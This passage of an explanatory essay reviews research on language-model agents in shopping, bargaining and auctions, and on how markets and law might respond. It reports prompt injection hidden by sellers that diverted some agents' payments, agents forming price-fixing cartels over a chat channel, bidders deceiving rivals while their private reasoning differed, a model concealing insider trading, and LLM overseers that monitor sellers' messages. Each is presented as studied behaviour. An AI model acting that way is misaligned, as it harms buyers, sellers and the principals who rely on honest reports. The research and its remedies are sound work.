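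Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in terms of price. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the added sentences looked equally strong when prices were equal, each winning at least 95 percent of choices, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. Some additions, such as a claim that thousands of customers had chosen the product, would be useful information if true. Saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product gives no more information than saying that 1 in 10 returns it, yet the first wording offset one of the largest price increases.

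Newer models show similar tendencies. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that position effects differ between models, and that sponsored labels hurt a product's chances of being chosen while store endorsements help. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning. A user who pays for more reasoning may therefore get an agent that is less influenced by placement.

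### Prices based on human clicks

Stores sell sponsored places because people are more likely to notice and click on them. The last row of the table shows that a single price for such a place would fit agents poorly, because the benefit differs between models. Paying to move a product from the bottom row of products to the top would make Claude about two and a half times as likely to choose it, but would barely help with Gemini, because the sponsored label cancels most of the benefit.

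Charging by the click doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a shop earns $40 from each sale and 1 in 20 people who click on its ad buys something, so a person's click is worth $2. Wadi and Ma found that agents search more extensively than people do. If agents open twice as many listings for each purchase, only 1 in 40 of their clicks leads to a sale, and an agent's click is worth $1.

If a click is worth $2 to a shop when it comes from a person and $1 when it comes from an agent, and half the clicks come from agents but the shop can't tell which, an average click is worth $1.50. A second-price auction can then send clicks to the wrong advertiser even if everyone bids honestly. A rival with the same profits that could recognise agents would bid $2 for people and $1 for agents. A shop that bid $1.50 every time would win only the agents' clicks and pay $1 for each, which is what they were worth.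 This is a form of the winner's curse, and the platform could prevent it by telling every advertiser which visitors were agents.

The platform would also have to change how it ranks and charges for ads. Ranking ads by bid times predicted clicks works badly if the predictions are based on human behaviour. An agent that chooses from the results page, as in the mock store, might also buy an advertised product without clicking on the ad, and the platform would then earn nothing from the ad. Charging for sales instead of clicks would avoid both problems, provided the platform could track which ads led to sales. Allouah and colleagues suggest that platforms might also make money by improving sellers' titles and images for agents.

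### A market where the first offer wins

Shopping agents in the mock store can't ask sellers questions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulates a market in which the businesses have agents too. A customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

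Suppose a customer wants a dish that usually costs $11, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. In the experiment, a complete match is worth $22 to the customer, twice the usual price, and anything less is worth nothing. If the agent pays $11, the customer gains $11 from a complete match but loses $11 if the restaurant turns out to have no live music.

When the search tool gave them the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. With ordinary search they did worse, but still better than a program that picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes without checking for the seating or music. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, did badly in both cases and sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

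When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many were listed.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose the first of three offers in 60 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, which did best on this test, chose the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this tendency explains part of the loss from longer lists, because an agent that contacts unsuitable businesses may get a bad offer first and accept it.

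In such a market, a restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices. Arrival order doesn't matter in a sealed-bid auction, and a marketplace could get the same effect by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this. It might work with the stronger models, which showed little preference for any position when choosing among three identical businesses in a list of search results.

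Resistance to dishonest sellers varied widely between models. In some trials, a business's description included fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about its competitors. In others, the business used *prompt injection*, hiding text that looks like an instruction to the agent, such as an order to choose this restaurant regardless of other factors. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

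These models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones may compare offers more carefully. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that make bookings, checks each model for bias towards the first offer before measuring its preferences, because a biased model's choice might show only which option it saw first.

### Why some good deals fail

Even agents that compare every offer will miss some deals that would benefit both sides when they bargain over prices. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this can happen with just one buyer and one seller, whatever the rules of the negotiation.

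Suppose a seller would accept any price above c for a used camera, and a buyer would pay anything up to v. Each knows only their own figure and believes that the other's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Ideally, the rules would have four properties:

- The camera changes hands whenever v is greater than c.
- Each person does best to be honest if the other is honest.
- Neither person expects to lose by taking part.
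- Nobody else has to put in money.

The theorem says that no rules have all four properties when the two figures are private, independent and drawn from overlapping ranges.

Under a VCG mechanism, the buyer pays what the camera is worth to the seller (c), and the seller receives what it is worth to the buyer (v), so neither can get a better price by lying. If v is $60 and c is $45, the buyer pays $45, the seller receives $60, and each gains $15. But the sale creates only $15 of value in total, so somebody has to subsidize it with the other $15. The subsidy averages $16.67 over all possible values of v and c, including those that lead to no trade.

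No other payment rule can avoid this. If two mechanisms make the same trades and both make honesty optimal, each person's expected payoffs under the two can differ only by a fixed amount. A buyer who values the camera at nothing gets a payoff of zero under VCG, so any fixed reduction would make that buyer refuse to take part. The same is true of a seller whose minimum is $100. The buyer's and seller's expected payoffs must therefore add up to at least $33.33, but the trades create only $16.67 of value.

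Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades fail. Suppose the buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the camera at v offers ⅔v + $8.33, and a seller with a minimum of c asks for ⅔c + $25, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least $25. The buyer who values the camera at $60 offers $48.33 and the seller with a minimum of $45 asks for $55, so they don't trade, even though the camera is worth $15 more to the buyer. This equilibrium achieves about 84 percent of the possible gains from trade.

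The theorem still applies when agents negotiate, because the agents and their rules together form a mechanism to which the principals report. If each agent plays the equilibrium strategy for its principal, both principals can safely tell their agents the truth, but the $15 deal fails. If the agents instead exchange their principals' figures and split the difference, every worthwhile deal goes through as long as both principals are honest. But the buyer then has a reason to understate its figure to its agent.

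A fixed price sometimes works for both sides. For example, if everyone knows that the buyer would pay at least $60 and the seller would accept $50, they can trade at $55.

### People, models and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and software bargain. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colours. If a red chip was worth 80 cents to one player and 30 cents to another, the first could give the second a green chip for a red one, gaining 30 cents while the second gained 20. Players took turns proposing swaps over nine turns and kept whatever value they gained.

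GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and *Bayesian agents* then played the same games. Bayesian agents are programs that estimate the other players' values from the swaps those players accept or refuse, and propose the swap with the highest expected gain. They gained the most. In the simplest version, with two colours, they achieved 74 percent of the highest possible total, which Qian and colleagues calculated as if everyone's values were known. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse.

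Similar totals came from different styles of bargaining. People often proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, and many said afterwards that fairness mattered to them. Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and had many proposals refused. The language models made offers that others readily accepted, sometimes giving up to five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money.

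Each kind of player faced only its own kind, so the experiment doesn't show how much a generous model would lose to a tough opponent. The players couldn't talk, the Bayesian agents were built for this one game, and both language models are now old. Still, if an agent gives too much away, its user might do better by exaggerating to it how much the chips on offer were worth, just as a bidder could gain by misstating an item's value to GPT-4o.

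### Standard messages and honest bids

Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange offers. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and pass on tasks, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data. Neither ensures that a negotiation produces a good deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested whether adding negotiation rules to these protocols would help.

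Two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces 400 points in total, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. The agents either negotiated freely, followed a fixed format for offers, or followed the format while a program checked their messages and sent back any that broke the rules.

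| Average share of the maximum when the agents reached a deal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free negotiation | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed format | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format with checking | 78% | 83% |

In free negotiation, both models did about as well as if they had split everything equally. The format helped the larger model find better trades but did little for the smaller one. Checking made the smaller model's results more consistent. With the format, every negotiation ended in a deal, though most did without it too.

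The checking program also ran in the study's VCG auctions, where Llama 4 Scout's winning bids were always truthful but Llama 3.1 8B's rarely were. A program can reject a late or badly formatted bid, but it can't check whether a bid is honest without knowing the bidder's value. In every trial with either model, the bidder who valued the item most won it, so a company that monitored only who won would have missed the difference. If the company replaced one model with the other, its agents might bid differently under the same rules.

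### Whose agent is it?

In the Magentic experiments, customers lose money because their agents make mistakes. An assistant may also have a conflict of interest if its operator earns money from sellers. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which the operator's instructions gently encourage a model to favour a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 percent. Asking for a table takes little effort, but users have to know they need to do it.

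Harm to users can be difficult to prove. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot got many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when people were offered a dollar in place of their book, there was no significant evidence that those who had talked to the chatbot valued their books less.

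Agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires a human agent such as a broker to be loyal to the client. The broker must act for the client's benefit and can't take a commission from the other side, or represent both sides, without the client's informed consent. A broker who takes a secret commission usually has to hand it over even if the client lost nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a similar duty for AI companies. Under it, a travel assistant's operator would have to get the user's informed consent to the airline's payment or turn the money down, and the user wouldn't have to prove that another flight would have been better.

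One objection is that software can't owe anybody a duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. The duty would therefore have to fall on a company, but different companies may have trained the model, run the shopping app and sold the ads. Lawmakers would have to decide which was responsible for a biased recommendation.

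A duty of loyalty could also conflict with how these companies make money. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made this argument about a proposal to impose similar duties on online platforms. They doubted that a company could put its users first while its directors owed duties to shareholders and its profits came from advertising. If users could waive the duty, companies might put the waiver in terms of service that few people read. If users couldn't, companies might withdraw some free assistants or start charging for them.

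A duty of loyalty would also not cover honest mistakes. An agent that favours the top row or the first offer may serve its user badly without serving anyone else, which is closer to carelessness than to disloyalty. The law has a separate duty of care for carelessness, but it would be hard to tell carelessness from disloyalty. For example, if a store runs the shopping agent, a preference for the top row makes the store's ad space more valuable, whether or not anyone intended it.

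Finally, an agent that serves its user well may harm the other side. An agent loyal to a buyer would conceal how much the buyer could pay, and it might get a better price by lying about a rival offer. Agency law doesn't allow human agents to commit fraud for their clients, so a duty of loyalty for software would need a similar limit. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a buyer's agent may stay silent when the seller's agent asks for the buyer's highest price.

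## Language-model agents that collude or deceive

An agent may serve its buyer well at the seller's expense, and several buyers' agents can do this together. Truthful auctions offer little protection against such collusion. Suppose a shop values an ad slot at $10, its only rival values it at $8, and both bid honestly in a second-price auction. The shop wins, pays $8 and gains $2, while the rival gets nothing. If the rival stays out and there is no minimum price, the shop pays nothing and gains $10. It could give the rival $4 for staying out, which would leave each of them $4 better off and the seller $8 worse off.

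This is consistent with the proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy, which shows only that no bidder can gain by changing its own bid alone. The rival gains from staying out only because the shop pays it. VCG has the same weakness. In the earlier example with two slots and advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2, honest bids bring the search engine $800 an hour. If the $2 advertiser, which wins nothing, stays out, the other two pay a total of only $400 an hour.

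Such a deal is easy to keep in a second-price auction. The shop still bids $10, so a rival that breaks the deal by bidding $8 loses. In a first-price auction, the shop has to lower its own bid to profit from the deal, and if it bids $1, the rival can win with $1.01. This may be why, as *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes, research on collusion has more often covered second-price auctions than first-price auctions.

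### Coordination without an agreement

The shop and its rival made an explicit agreement. In *tacit* coordination, bidders make no promises, but each keeps its bid low because it expects rivals to respond to a higher bid by raising theirs. The distinction matters legally because antitrust law generally requires an agreement (Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

Bidders can coordinate tacitly only if auctions are repeated. Suppose two bidders value every item at $1 and can bid up to 95 cents in steps of 5 cents, with ties broken by a coin toss. In a single first-price auction, both would bid 95 cents and earn 2.5 cents each on average. If both bid 20 cents instead, each would earn 40 cents on average. Either could earn 75 cents once by bidding 25 cents, but if the rival then bid 95 cents in every later auction, both would go back to earning 2.5 cents on average.

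Let δ be the weight a bidder gives to the next auction relative to the current one. Coordination can last if

δ ≥ (payoff from cheating once − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cheating once − payoff from competing).

In this example, δ must be at least 35/72.5, or about 0.48. In a second-price auction, the cheater would pay 20 cents instead of 25, which raises the threshold only to 0.52. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition for sellers who set prices.

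### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Most experiments on collusion between language models involve sellers. Bidders have similar incentives, since a bidder that keeps its bid low is like a seller that keeps its price high.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents didn't know the formula for demand and couldn't communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. With costs scaled to $1 a unit, the competitive price was $1.47 and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was $1.92.

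The agents received one of two prompts, with 21 runs for each. The first said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods. The second stressed that the agents shouldn't undermine profitability, and it led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged $1.79 with the second prompt, so the behaviour was not unique to an old model.

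To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by about 4 cents. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about 4 cents. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone wouldn't explain the opposite effects.

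The agents retaliated only mildly. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one firm was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. Fear of a price war seems to have mattered more than punishment.

A firm might not realise that its agent behaves this way. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

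### Low bids in first-price auctions

The best-known result on collusion between bidding algorithms comes from software much simpler than language models. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two *Q-learning* agents that valued every item at $1 and chose among bids from 5 to 95 cents. Each agent estimates the long-run payoff from each bid. It usually submits the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates the estimate for the bid it just used. In 1,000 runs of up to a million auctions, the price settled at 95 cents in second-price auctions but at an average of 24 cents in first-price ones.

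These agents kept no record of past bids, so they couldn't plan to punish each other. Suppose both bid 30 cents until one finds that 40 cents wins every time. The other starts losing and tries different bids. In a first-price auction, the winner saves money by bidding just above its rival, so the next bid they both settle on tends to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no such incentive to bid lower. The agents' estimates of the payoff from bidding 30 cents also stay high while they aren't using that bid, so they eventually return to it.

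The low bids disappeared when the seller revealed the lowest bid that would have won. An agent could then update all its estimates at once and see that bidding 30 cents would earn nothing against a rival bidding 40. Google gave bidders this information when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format in 2019. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents also learn what every other bid would have earned, which helps explain why they bid competitively in first-price auctions.

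Fish and colleagues tried a similar first-price auction with two GPT-4 agents that had the same value for every item. They ran 12 sets of 300 auctions with each of two prompts. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, which implies a price of about 77 percent of the value. When told instead that higher bids win more often, each earned only 0.6 percent, and the price was close to the full value.

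Language models can also bid low in repeated first-price auctions, though not nearly as low as the Q-learning agents. They did so even though they saw the lowest bid that would have won, which had made Q-learning agents bid competitively. The low bids may not show coordination, because GPT-4o also bids imperfectly in auctions where it has no history with its rivals, and Fish and colleagues tested for retaliation only in the pricing experiment.

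They didn't run a second-price version, so it remains unclear whether language models, like Q-learning agents, bid lower in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* cautions that the Q-learning result comes from specific implementations of the algorithm. The mechanism behind it also depends on long trial and error, whereas a language model can read the rules and plan from the first round. A strong model might bid its full value in a second-price auction because it knows the theory. If it instead tried to reach a long-term understanding with a single rival, the thresholds of 0.48 and 0.52 suggest the auction format would make little difference.

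### Impatience, unequal data and more sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested how easily collusion breaks down when agents differ, using the same kind of market as Fish and colleagues. They told patient agents to weight the next period's profit at 95 percent of the current period's, and short-sighted agents to consider only the current period. They ran each pairing ten times with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The competitive price was again $1.47.

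| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | $2.31 | $1.04 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $2.00 | $1.05 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | $1.05 | $1.03 |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 | $1.44 |

Two patient DeepSeek agents set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 percent when one agent was short-sighted and to 7 percent when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Both changes fit the theory, because a short-sighted seller isn't deterred by later punishment and a seller that can't see a price cut can't respond to it. Milder wording in the prompt may not lower prices much. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed.

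GPT-5-mini's prices moved in the same direction but overshot. Its patient agents charged $2.31, more than the $1.92 that would have maximised their joint profit. Its short-sighted agents charged $1.05, barely above cost, although each could have earned more by charging a higher price. An instruction to avoid collusion also pushed most prices close to cost. The wording of the instructions clearly affected the model's prices, but they didn't match the competitive price.

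Adding sellers seemed to lower prices. With DeepSeek agents, the average price was $2.00 with three sellers and $1.63 with four. With five, the agents never settled on a stable price, and the lowest price at the end averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues describe the last two figures as 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level, but they use the competitive price for two sellers, and more sellers would lower that price too. Lee puts it at $1.33 for four sellers in such a market, so $1.63 is 23 percent too high, about the same excess as with two sellers. By the same calculation, the competitive price with five sellers is $1.31, and $1.51 is about 15 percent above it.

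### Markets with several models

The evidence is mixed on whether a market with different models is more competitive than one with identical agents, which may find it easier to coordinate. Pairing DeepSeek with a Q-learning agent prevented a stable price, and the average price ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one made almost no difference, as the price was still 21 percent above the competitive level. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one.

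Lee tested four cheap models from different companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs of each combination. The table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, from 0 percent (competitive profits) to 100 percent (monopoly profits).

| Models in the market | Share of the possible gain |
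|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

Mixed markets as a group captured 31 percent of the gain, compared with 40 percent for single-model markets, but this difference could be due to chance. The market with one of each model earned close to competitive profits, though the evidence that mixing caused this is weaker after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Mixing Gemini with Claude, if anything, made collusion more profitable.

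The model that kept prices up often earned less than the models that followed its lead. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and tended to settle at the highest price, but Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below it and earned more. Fish and colleagues found something similar when they gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and made more profit. So even when agents collude, a firm may gain by giving its agent more aggressive instructions than its rival does.

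### Sellers that can exchange messages

In the experiments above, agents could communicate only through their prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), sellers could write to one another. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. When a buyer's bid was at least as high as a seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The sellers in these conditions ran on GPT-4.1.

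| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages between sellers | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

GPT-4.1-mini read each seller's private reasoning, but not its messages, and rated the reasoning for coordination from 1 to 4. When sellers could message one another, these ratings were higher, and asking prices were higher and closer together. The effect on trade prices is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap. Sellers who could message one another also earned less on average, apparently because they held out for high prices and made fewer trades. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests roughly 40 trades a session with messages and 80 without, out of a possible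 150.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price in that range would balance supply and demand. A price above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the sellers' reasoning or messages also show that they were coordinating.

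Some messages between agents are hard to interpret as anything but collusion. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated market in which one agent proposed "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle" and told another not to undercut. The agents' only stated goal was to maximise profit. According to the post, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels.

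The overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' study was another language model that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them if it detected collusion. It reduced coordination and lowered prices, but it had almost no effect on prices when the sellers also received a message from their CEO threatening to decommission them if they didn't keep their margins healthy. That pressure may have made each seller refuse low offers without coordinating, in which case monitoring messages wouldn't have helped.

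### Deception between bidders

Bidders may also mislead one another without colluding. *Do Language Models Deceive?* tested several leading models in art auctions under four conditions and reported deceptive tactics in 44 percent of competitive interactions. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. They pretended not to be interested or tried to misdirect rivals, while their private reasoning differed from what they said publicly.

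The models classified these tactics themselves. A model's own label can reveal the purpose of a tactic, but models may use words like "misdirection" inconsistently, and asking for a label may steer their reasoning toward those categories. The 44 percent figure would be more convincing if independent raters had applied one definition to every model. The definition of deception also matters. A bidder in a first-price auction that offers $5 for an item it values at $10 hasn't lied, because a bid in that format isn't a statement of value.

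Measured deception also depends on the test. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed all references to deception and strategy from a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources. They still classed 29 percent of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, compared with 22 percent when the agents competed. A high rate of deception in an auction therefore doesn't show that competition caused it.

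In a well-known test, a model acting as a stock trader hid its insider trading. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that this doesn't show the model had formed its own aim to deceive, because the experiment supplied the role and the goal. Where the aim came from matters less to an auctioneer, since real bidding agents also get a role and a profit goal from their principals.

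Deception doesn't necessarily help the principal. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents deceived in more than 84 percent of cases by default. When explicitly permitted to deceive, GPT-5 deceived more often but got no better results, and the win rate of some other models fell from 80 to 66 percent.

Pretending not to be interested doesn't help a bidder in a second-price auction where bidders know their own values, because a rival does best by bidding its own value regardless of what other bidders say. In a first-price auction, the pretense might persuade a rival to bid less. It could also work in art auctions under either rule if bidders care about resale prices and treat one another's interest as evidence of what a work is worth.

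### Remedies

Changing the auction format can make one kind of collusion harder and another easier. A first-price rule gives members of a bidding ring a reason to cheat one another, but it led Q-learning agents to bid much lower. A minimum price helps under either rule. If the seller in the opening example set a minimum of $6, the ring could lower the price only from $8 to $6. But the item would go unsold if nobody valued it at $6 or more.

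*Limits on communication* make explicit deals harder to arrange and give bidders fewer opportunities to mislead one another. They would do little harm to most ad auctions, since advertisers don't need to talk to one another to bid. But the agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without messages, and a single agency that bids for two rivals can keep one of them out without any messages between them.

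Changing the information given to bidders can help or hurt competition. Revealing the lowest winning bid helps a simple learning agent see that it should bid more, but a patient agent could use the same information to notice when a rival breaks a tacit understanding. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing software, and their results support restricting sellers' access to competitors' data. However, GPT-5-mini agents charged 42 percent more than the competitive price even when only one could see the other's past prices.

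Model diversity is hard to use as a policy because its effect depends on which models are mixed. If a regulator had required two of the four sellers in Lee's all-Gemini market to switch to Claude, collusion might have become more profitable.

Instructions not to collude are easy to add, but the evidence on whether they work conflicts. They worked with GPT-5-mini in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment. According to Lee's summary of *Institutional AI* (2026), where pairs of models chose how much to produce, external enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt didn't. Firms also have little reason to add an instruction that cuts their margin to 4 cents, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have added it.

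Oversight therefore has to cover bids and prices as well as messages. Low or similar bids do not prove collusion, because a model can bid low by mistake and several models' bids can rise and fall together without coordination. An investigator would want to know how the same agents bid against other rivals and whether they respond when one of them departs from the shared pattern.

Firms can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." It is less clear how to divide the blame when several firms' agents keep prices high without an agreement. In Lee's markets, a rule that punished only the firm that led prices up would often have punished firms using Gemini, while firms using Claude and DeepSeek kept larger profits.
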